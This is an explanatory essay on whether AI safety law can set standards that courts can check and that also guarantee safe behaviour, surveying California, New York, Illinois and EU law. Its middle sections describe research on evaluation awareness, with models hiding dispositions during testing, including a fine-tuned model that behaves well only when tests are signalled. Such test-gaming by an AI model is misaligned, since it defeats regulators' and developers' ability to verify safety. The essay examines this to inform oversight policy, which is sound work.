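# Can a legal standard for AI be checkable in court and also guarantee safe behaviour?

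## What would it mean for a standard to be both checkable in court and a guarantee of safety?

An AI safety law requires companies that build or sell AI systems to limit the harm those systems can do. The European Union, South Korea and California have each passed one since 2024. Lawmakers worry about harms ranging from unfair decisions about loans and jobs to catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Every such law contains at least one *standard*, a condition that a company or its system must meet.

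People rely on a legal standard for two purposes. A judge has to decide, from evidence, whether a company met it, and the public wants to conclude from a favourable decision that the system will behave safely. But meeting a standard doesn't always ensure safety. For example, a motorist who keeps to the speed limit may still run somebody over. Road law works despite this because one collision does limited damage, and because police, insurers and engineers have a century of accidents to learn from. Neither applies to an AI system that could kill thousands of people in a single failure, so a lawmaker worried about such a system has reason to want a standard that a court can check and that also guarantees safe behaviour.

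### Two properties

We can think of a standard as a test, C, that a court applies to a record of evidence, E, to reach a verdict of compliant or not compliant. The record contains whatever the rules of evidence allow, such as documents, computer logs, test results, and testimony from engineers and experts.

A standard is *court-verifiable* when courts given the same admissible evidence would reach the same verdict on compliance, at tolerable cost. It is *outcome-guaranteeing* when any system that meets it will avoid causing the specified harm, either with certainty or with a stated high probability. It is easy to write a standard with only one of these properties. Courts could verify compliance with a rule that every model's name must begin with a vowel, but the rule would not protect anyone. A rule that every model must be safe would guarantee safety if firms obeyed it, but two judges with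 the same evidence could easily disagree about whether a model complied.

Certainty is rarely available for any machine, so a useful guarantee usually has the form "the probability of harm is at most δ", where δ (delta) is a small number fixed in advance. Engineers call the probability that remains after all safeguards the *residual risk*. Civil aviation already sets such limits. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes bringing the method to AI, cites a maximum of 10⁻⁹ failures per working hour, or one per billion hours, for a critical function such as flight control. Less serious failures have higher limits. For example, the International Federation of Airworthiness gives one per thousand flight hours for minor failures under the European rules for vertical take-off aircraft. No calculation yields the right δ. Levy and Perl treat the choice as a normative decision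 for a public authority, and complain that no major AI framework has made it.

The number also means little without its unit, because a limit that sounds strict per conversation can still leave a high chance of failure over a year. Suppose a statute tolerates one catastrophic failure per billion conversations, and a popular model holds a billion conversations in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63 per cent.

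### What courts do with doubt

Courts deal with uncertainty through the burden and standard of proof, which are separate from δ. The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* determines how convinced the court must be. Most civil cases require that a claim be more likely true than not, and criminal cases require that no reasonable doubt remain. A finding that "the failure rate is below δ" therefore involves two probabilities, the failure rate itself and the probability that the claim about it is true. Even a small doubt about the claim can raise the overall estimate of the failure rate far above δ. Suppose a judge is 95 per cent sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, and thinks that if this is wrong the true rate is once in a thousand hours. The judge's overall estimate is then about one failure in 20,000 hours, even though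 95 per cent is far more confidence than most civil cases require.

Legal writers often contrast "standards" with "rules", which is a narrower use of "standard" than the one here. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before anyone acts ("drive no faster than 50"), while a court sets a standard's content afterwards ("drive no faster than is reasonable"). Rules take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to apply, both for the people trying to obey them and for the judge. Kaplow also argues that when people can easily work out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect it. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) points out that the level of detail is a separate choice, since legislators can make a rule crude or intricate. Court-verifiability therefore favours content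 that lawmakers fix early. But fixing it early makes the outcome worse, because the command tends to catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, and AI developers change their methods faster than legislatures meet.

In work from the late 1980s on incomplete contracts, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore distinguished what the parties to a deal can observe from what they can verify to a court. This distinction matters more for AI than for most products. A buyer and a seller may both know that the goods are shoddy, but if neither can prove it to an outsider, a clause about quality is of little use. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, a review of this literature, concludes that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did, and that people rely on reputation and repeated dealings instead. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe have no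 dealings with the developer to rely on. Engineers at an AI company may also know things about a model that a judge cannot verify, and even they may be unable to observe some facts, such as whether the model has picked up an objective it does not reveal. The contract models leave out this second difficulty.

### One statute in four wordings

Regulators can choose from three basic kinds of standard, which *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government steps in. A *design standard* (the paper's term is "technology-based") governs how the firm acts by prescribing a particular feature, method or limit. A *performance standard* prescribes a result and leaves the method to the firm. A *management-based standard* requires the firm to plan, document and follow its own process for controlling a risk.

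Now imagine a legislature that wants to prevent AI systems from causing mass casualties, and has four drafts of the operative clause.

| Wording | Kind of standard | Court-verifiable? | Outcome-guaranteeing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Train below a set amount of computation" | Design | Yes | Only if no system under the limit can do the harm |
| "Pass test T" | Performance, by proxy | Yes | Only if results on T predict behaviour in use |
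| "Follow your published safety plan" | Management-based | In part: it depends on how precise the plan is and who can see the firm's records | Only if the plan works |
| "Cause no mass-casualty event" | Performance, on the harm itself | Only after the event | Yes, by definition |

Computation here means the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. A court can establish it from hardware records and logs, though the parties may dispute which operations count. But a limit on computation may still fail to prevent harm. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) mention a drug-discovery model much smaller than the large language models behind chatbots. It ran for less than six hours on an in-house server and produced 40,000 molecules in the toxicity range its designers had set, including the nerve agent VX. Designing a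 molecule is far from making a weapon, but a cap designed for large language models would have allowed that system. Guha and colleagues call this a regulatory mismatch, and they want lawmakers to ask of any AI rule whether firms can comply with it and whether compliance would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost.

A pass on test T is just as easy to establish, but it guarantees nothing unless somebody knows why the result carries over to situations outside the test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) uses car crash tests as an example. American rules require a car to protect its occupants in a crash at 35 miles an hour. A slower crash means less deceleration and, because force equals mass times acceleration, less force, so a car that passes at 35 will also pass at 25. The paper contrasts this with a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. The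 regulator writes a list of dangerous and innocent requests, and the toy sorts them all correctly. But every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", and the toy has learned to refuse on that word alone, so it answers a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

Stanovsky and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that benchmarks cannot support regulation of deep learning until somebody has a causal theory of it. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, based on trials alone, because they can use results from a representative sample to predict how similar patients will respond. A test without a theory behind it can still support a prediction if later uses resemble the tested ones. That condition is hard to meet for a general-purpose model with millions of inventive users.

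The clause about a published plan reflects how several current laws work. They rely on a *frontier AI framework*, a document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law may require the developer to publish and follow it. A court can compare a firm's conduct with its plan if the plan is specific and someone reveals the conduct, but neither is certain. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the Californian law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

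Coglianese and Lazer find that management-based regulation works best where firms differ greatly and the regulator has trouble monitoring their outputs. That describes AI well, but a regulator who cannot monitor outputs also cannot easily tell whether a firm's plan worked. The food-safety rules they studied reduce this problem by adding a check on the product. An American meat plant writes its own hazard plan, sets its own limits at each critical point and keeps records, but federal inspectors may also take samples to be tested for bacteria. If the plant ships contaminated meat, it is in violation even if its records are in order. No comparable test exists for what an AI system will do next year.

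The remaining clause forbids the catastrophe itself. Any system that meets it causes no mass-casualty event, so the guarantee holds, but only because the clause restates it. Nobody can tell on the day of release which systems comply. A court can find a breach after people have died, and it can confidently find compliance only once the system has been switched off for good. The definition of an outcome-guaranteeing standard does not specify when a verdict must be available, but for practical purposes it should, because the public wants one it can rely on before the harm.

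### The same-record argument

Each of the first three drafts guarantees safety only if a condition holds that the court does not examine. There is a general argument that drafting a better test cannot close this gap while the evidence stays the same.

1. A court decides on the record E and on nothing else.
2. Suppose that a safe system and an unsafe system leave the same record.
3. The test C has only E to work with, so it returns the same verdict on both.
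4. If the verdict is a pass, an unsafe system has met the standard, and the standard guarantees nothing. If the verdict is a fail, the court has turned away a safe system.

The answer depends on whether such pairs of systems exist. With ordinary products they arise by accident, as when an X-ray misses a hairline crack. With AI models they can also arise through *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during evaluation produces the same behavioural record as a model that never had it.

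*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a formal version of this. It assumes that evaluators observe only a finite set of interactions, that the model can adjust its behaviour to cues that correlate with testing, and that two possible dispositions for the model agree on everything the evaluators observe but differ elsewhere. The probability of any given test conversation is a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's questions and the model's replies, averaged over the cues. If the two dispositions give the same reply probabilities at every step, the products match, and so does every score or summary computed from them. No decision procedure using those data can tell the two apart better than chance. To show that such models can be built, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, that complied perfectly when the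 prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the signal was only implicit.

The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result". It proves that an unsafe twin is possible but not how likely one is, and courts decide on likelihood. In Bayesian terms, the odds that a system is unsafe after the court has seen the record equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the record's probability if the system is unsafe to its probability if the system is safe. For a pair with identical records that ratio is one, so the record doesn't change the odds. The tests still rule out every unsafe system that would have failed them. A judge might reasonably find that a model which passed is probably safe, based on how the developer trained it and how similar models have turned out. That finding could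 meet the civil standard of proof without showing that the risk is anywhere near as low as one in a billion.

The argument also doesn't apply to every claim a law might contain. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for establishing bounds on bias and robustness, and for showing that a model has a capability. For example, a model that has written a working cyberattack is clearly able to write one. But they don't think these tests can show that a model has no hidden objective or disposition to deceive, which is the kind of claim that catastrophic-risk laws depend on.

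### Ways out

A legislature can escape the argument by changing one of its ingredients, and each change has a cost.

Two systems that answer every test question alike may still differ in their internal computations or in how their developers trained them, so evidence about those things may distinguish them. Outside checkers seldom have that evidence. Seth and Sankarapu rank access on five levels: behaviour alone, documentation, partial views of the internals, full inspection of the model's weights, and access embedded in the state. They call the difference between the access a legal claim presupposes and the access independent checkers have the *audit gap*. More access would not be enough by itself. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a given internal feature corresponds to reliably good conduct, and Seth and Sankarapu agree that the science of reading models' internals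 is too immature to close the gap alone.

A standard can settle for a weaker guarantee. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set δ and the range of inputs that a certificate covers. A statistical tool would then estimate the failure rate within that range by randomly perturbing inputs and running the system on them, without access to the model's internals. A second laboratory could repeat the procedure with the same δ and range to confirm or refute the certificate, which is very nearly the definition of court-verifiable. The certificate covers random disturbances, but not deliberate attacks. It also assumes that the model's scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl note that this assumption can fail, for example when language models are given text with random typing errors.

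Any statistical guarantee also needs the model to behave in use as it did under test. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much its behaviour can differ. If the model's inputs carry an amount of information I about whether it is being tested, the probability of any given action can differ between test and use by at most √(2I). If the inputs carry no such information, the probabilities are the same. But 0.005 nats (under a hundredth of a bit) is enough for the limit to allow a difference of ten percentage points. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, the information could be no more than 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ nats, and it is hard to imagine anyone proving that in court.

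Another option is to refuse every system that its developer has not shown to be safe. Both twins then fail, so the public is protected from the unsafe one but loses the benefits of the safe one. Regulators sometimes accept less when they cannot determine a probability. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, exempts certain cabin safety equipment from the usual probability analysis, because so many different things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability. The agency instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations, which it can check but which do not guarantee safety. That is easier to accept for an escape slide, which matters only once something else has gone wrong, than for a system that could itself cause the disaster.

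Finally, the court can wait until an unsafe system causes harm. The record will then include that harm, which distinguishes the system from a safe one that had looked the same. The prospect of liability may make developers careful in advance, but a verdict that comes after the harm can't guarantee safety.

### The easy cases

Some standards have both properties, and the simplest is a ban that people obey. If nobody builds a forbidden class of system, no system of that class can hurt anyone, and we can know this without understanding how such systems work. As the computation limit in the toy statute falls towards zero, it approaches a ban and its guarantee gets stronger. Whether a court can verify obedience depends on how the law defines the class. Quantities of hardware and electricity are fairly easy to establish, but a ban on models with "dangerous capabilities" is much harder to apply.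 Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that it is not self-evident how to put such a phrase into practice, and that doing so is sometimes not technically feasible. A ban also leaves other routes to the same harm open. Guha and colleagues doubt that rules aimed at language models would do much against biological weapons if the laboratories and raw materials stayed available. Nor does a ban help with the systems that a society decides to allow, which still need a standard.

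A narrow device with few states is the other easy case. Take an interlock that keeps a machine from starting while its guard is open, with three on-off inputs and two internal states. It has 2³ × 2 = 16 combinations. An engineer can test them all in a morning and give a judge the results, which cover everything the device does unless a part is worn or broken. Because the record is complete, a safe version and an unsafe one cannot produce the same record. Aviation regulators have a formal category for such devices. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) classifies a custom chip as "simple" only if a comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. The criteria include the number of states and the number of transitions between them.

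A language model falls far outside this category. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts just twenty pieces long, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A pocket calculator also accepts more sums than anyone could try, though, and engineers trust it because they designed its circuits and can reason from the design to every answer. The developers of a language model have no such design, because training set the values of its billions of weights. The FAA guidance cautions that an item built entirely from simple items may itself be complex. Each unit of a neural network only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function, but nobody can yet work out from billions of those units how the whole network will respond to an arbitrary prompt.

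## What do current AI safety laws ask a court to check?

American state laws on large AI models mostly regulate the developer's conduct rather than what the model does. They cover which documents the developer publishes, which incidents it reports, and whether it keeps its own promises. The EU AI Act is more ambitious, since several of its articles require a result, but it leaves much of the detail to standards committees and the companies themselves.

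California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the template for the state laws. Its enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York passed a rather different law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, then replaced its text in 2026 with one close to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

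All three laws concern *catastrophic risk*, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. None of the laws prohibits developers from creating such a risk.

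The table lists the main duties, along with two Californian laws from September 2026 on auditors. The state penalties for developers apply only to large ones, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

| Duty | What a court would examine | What compliance shows about the model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE, SB 315: publish a frontier AI framework | Whether the document exists and covers the listed topics | Nothing directly | California: $1m per violation. New York and Illinois: $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
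| Same laws: follow the framework | The developer's conduct, against its own text | Only as much as the framework's tests and safeguards can show | Same |
| Same laws: summarise risk assessments at release | Whether the summaries exist and match the assessments | What the developer's own tests found | Same |
| Same laws: make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The statement, the facts, and the developer's grounds for it | That the developer's claims were true or at least reasonable | Same |
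| Same laws: report critical safety incidents | What the developer knew, and when it reported | Little about the future | Same |
| SB 315: hire an independent auditor every year | Whether the audit took place and the developer published it | Whether the developer kept to its framework | Same as for other Illinois duties |
| SB 813: no duty on developers | An audit, as evidence in a lawsuit over harm | Depends on the audit | None |
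| AB 1405: auditors must register and stay independent | The auditor's registration, business ties and report | Nothing directly | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| EU Act, Article 9: manage the risks of a high-risk system | The provider's risk records and test results | That the provider found the remaining risk acceptable | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
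| EU Act, Article 15: achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Tests, declared accuracy, and any technical standard the provider followed | How well the system performs under the tested conditions | Same |
| EU Act, Article 55: assess and mitigate the systemic risks of the largest models | Evaluations, adversarial tests and safeguards | That the developer looked for dangers and acted on what it found | Same |

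### Keeping to a plan

The main duty in SB 53 is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the Act doesn't set a threshold, choose a test or fix a level of risk.

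How much a court can check therefore depends on how the developer drafts its framework. Suppose Company A promises to withhold any model that raises amateurs' scores on a weapon-planning exercise more than 20 per cent above those of a control group, while Company B promises to apply safeguards "where appropriate". Both promises cover the topic, but a court could find Company A in breach from the records of one experiment, whereas it would struggle to find Company B in breach of anything. Since developers are penalised for breaking their promises, they have a reason to make vague ones. New York's amended text weakens this incentive a little by requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic.

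The ban on false statements lets a court look more directly at the model's behaviour. If a developer announces that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with weapons, and its own logs show that they usually fail, a court can find a violation without consulting the framework. But the ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a model hid a dangerous disposition well enough to fool its developer, the developer would not violate the ban by calling the model safe. The court would examine the developer's grounds for its belief, as courts are used to doing, and would learn of the disposition only if the developer had found it.

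California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", which determine whom the law covers. The department must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model or company meets these definitions. The law gives no similar instruction about the contents of a framework.

The penalties are also small for these companies, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information about their models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act's penalty clause does not mention them.

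### New York's ban on risky releases

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. Developers also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against such a risk. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

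The amending act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the whole article and replaces it with one that has no ban on risky releases, no duty to put appropriate safeguards in place and no provision for injunctions. The amendment also cut the penalties to a tenth of their earlier size and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The new text still uses the word "reasonable", but applies it to such things as the developer's statements, its belief that an incident has occurred, and its reporting schedule, rather than to how dangerous a released model may be.

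The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists New York's former ban on unreasonable risk under "strict liability", meaning liability without fault. That is right in one respect, since the ban did not depend on what the developer knew. But to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a judge would probably have weighed its size against the model's benefits and the cost of further precautions, which is much closer to ordinary negligence law. Two judges with the same evidence could easily have weighed these differently, so it would have been harder for a court to check compliance with the ban than with a duty to publish a document. The ban also did not guarantee safety, because a model that behaved well in every test could have met the legal standard and still been dangerous.

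The ban would still have given the state a way to act before anyone was hurt. For example, New York's Attorney General might learn that a developer is about to release a model that, by the developer's own tests, gives amateurs substantial help with a pathogen. The Attorney General could have sued to stop the release under the 2025 text. Under the amended text, there is no violation as long as the developer's framework permits the release and the developer describes the risk honestly, so the Attorney General would have to use some other law.

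The amendment also removed the 2025 text's requirement that developers record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep those records for five years after the model's withdrawal. With those records, a court could have asked an independent laboratory to repeat the test. The new article requires summaries of risk assessments but no such records. The amendment therefore moved the law further from safety without making the developer's safety claims any easier to check.

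### Auditing a framework that can change

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check on frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed that May to replace the bill's entire text, gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may not make payment depend on the findings, but it may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

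The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and must describe any material deviations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists both among the enacted law's requirements.

The May text does not define substantial compliance. Lawyers generally use the phrase for conduct that meets a rule's essential requirements despite minor lapses. This works well enough when a legislature wrote the rule, because the auditor can consider the rule's purpose. In Illinois, however, the developer writes most of the rule, decides which parts are firm commitments, and may rewrite it at any time. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the law sets no test for the justification.

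Substantial compliance means roughly that the developer followed, in all important respects, the plan in force at the time. Suppose a framework requires two independent laboratories to test a model's safeguards before release, but the developer has results from only one and a rival is about to launch. If the developer releases the model anyway, the auditor should report a material deviation, and the Attorney General can sue. If it first amends the framework to require only one laboratory, it has complied, even though the model and the evidence for its safety are the same. The public might not learn of the change until after the release.

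An audit of this kind can still be useful. The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor can also compare the dates of framework changes and releases to catch a developer that rewrote its framework to excuse something it had already done. The section under audit also bans false statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, this requires the auditor to check whether the developer's public claims match its internal evidence, which seems to be the part of the audit most likely to produce evidence about safety.

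A court would apply a stricter test than the auditor. The penalty clause omits the word "substantially" and covers any failure by a developer to comply with its framework, although the size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation. The Attorney General could therefore sue over a lapse that the auditor considered minor, but would first have to learn of it. Under the May text, the developer may redact the audit report to protect trade secrets and security, even in the copy it gives the state.

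The Illinois law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. In June 2026, two members of Congress circulated a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would add this judgment. Under the draft, licensed auditors would assess both the adequacy of a developer's framework and the developer's compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis prepared for a hearing that July.

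### Rules for auditors in California

California now has rules for AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. An earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly audit, according to the committee's analysis, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a similar duty in the first version of RAISE. Neither bill still included the requirement when it passed. The committee suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of a settled framework for who may audit and by what standards, and it quotes a letter in which four industry groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to help build such a profession.

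AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must join a state register before selling audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous twelve months. Their reports must list any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This could matter a good deal in court, because a judge could see how far the auditor's access fell short of what the conclusions needed.

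SB 813 creates a more select group, "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to use one of these organisations as a condition of doing business.

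The final text contains no *safe harbour*, a provision that shields a firm from some liability if it meets a stated standard. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the audit to the jury, but the jury can decide that it proves very little. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability either.

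SB 813, like RAISE, lost its wording about outcomes before it passed. The version the committee examined in July would have set up a commission to write "advanced safety standards", including criteria for whether a system had "achieved and maintained a level of risk that is appropriate", given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse, and the severity and likelihood of harm. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge AI in every sector from healthcare to transport. The final act omits both the commission and the requirement for an appropriate level of risk. Instead, the state will judge whether an organisation is competent to assess risks, and the organisation will propose its own metrics.

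### Required results in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for two groups of systems. *High-risk* systems are those used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and education, or as safety components of regulated products. General-purpose models with *systemic risk* are the most capable ones, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

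Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". No other provision in these laws comes as close to setting δ, the maximum probability of harm that a standard would need to specify to guarantee outcomes. But the Act gives no value for δ. The provider chooses the threshold, which must suit the system's purpose, and initially also judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. A court can confirm that the provider fixed its threshold before testing and that the system then met it. But the Act gives the court very little guidance on whether, for example, one wrongful rejection in a thousand job applications is acceptable.

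Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means continuing to work despite errors, faults and unexpected inputs. This is a performance standard, so a breach would be a defect in the system itself, even if the provider's paperwork was in order. The word "appropriate" makes the standard difficult to apply. The same article directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring these qualities, which suggests that legislators knew the measurements were unfinished. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a court can at least compare that figure with test results.

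European product law has a standard way of making such phrases easier to apply, and the AI Act adopts it. It works roughly as follows:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a technical standard for a requirement, such as robustness.
2. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard*.
3. The provider builds its system to the standard and carries out a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for declaring that a product meets the legal requirements. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, the provider does this itself, without an outside body.
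4. Authorities must then presume that the system meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. This is the *presumption of conformity*. An authority that disagrees has to show why.

The presumption makes compliance with the Act much easier for a court to check, because a judge can compare a system with a detailed standard instead of debating what is appropriate. It also means that the committee that writes the standard decides what counts as safe. Compliance is evidence of safe behaviour if the committee chooses a robustness test that predicts how a system behaves in use. But if the committee can only agree on a list of documents to keep, a provider can earn the presumption for a system that fails when conditions change. Standards bodies have to work with existing measurement methods, and the Act doesn't supply the ones that are missing.

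The drafters did not think that compliance guarantees safety. Article 82 applies when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The national authority must then require the company to remove the risk, and the company can't use its compliance as a defence. This works only if somebody notices the danger, but a court's finding that a system complies doesn't prevent the authorities from acting later. None of the three American state laws has a comparable provision.

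Article 55 requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The Act does not define how much mitigation is enough. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity. A developer that rejects the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

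Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and goes ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This resembles New York's deleted ban, except that here the developer defines unacceptable risk. The Commission can challenge a weak definition, because the duty in Article 55 applies whatever the code contains, and the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine. The fines are also large enough to matter. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

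### Trust but verify

Defenders of the state laws value them for the evidence they produce, and do not claim that compliance shows a model to be safe. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that can inform later laws. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The report is not disinterested, since one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped to lead the 2025 California report that first set out this approach and has since joined Anthropic. Its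 argument still has force, because a legislature that had fixed a detailed safety test in 2023 would by now be enforcing a test for models that nobody uses.

SB 53 would probably allow a very thin safety framework, but a court could reject one with no protocols in it, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". ARI, the advocacy group that complained of the law's lack of verification, slightly overstates the problem when it says that SB 53 sets no minimum standard and that a company could publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing" about these risks. Its stronger objection is that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act because it banned unreasonable risk, but New York removed that ban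 a few months later.

Some developers that the laws regulate also want stricter rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a June 2026 essay that it was time for binding rules modelled on aviation, with mandatory tests by qualified third parties and the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. The Assembly committee quotes the essay at length. Anthropic is large and may find such rules easier to meet than a smaller rival would, but its view is some evidence that mandatory testing is feasible.

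On whether SB 53 provides for verification, ARI seems to me to have the better of the argument.

California's Act gives the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, no express power to inspect a model or demand a company's test records. The office gets summaries on a schedule that the developer may propose. The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the Attorney General, but New York's amended act has no such protection. Illinois will have an independent check from 2028, so the objection is weaker there.

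The case for these laws as a source of evidence also depends on what developers must report, and the definitions are narrow. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls is a separate category, but it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that escaped its developer's control without deceiving or hurting anyone would generally fall outside the definition. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses. New York's 2025 text would have required developers to report some, because it covered the escape of a model's weights, or the critical failure of a safety control, whenever the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Singer and colleagues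 themselves write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York may be able to act sooner, because its amended law lets the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

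## What happened when these laws met their first disputes?

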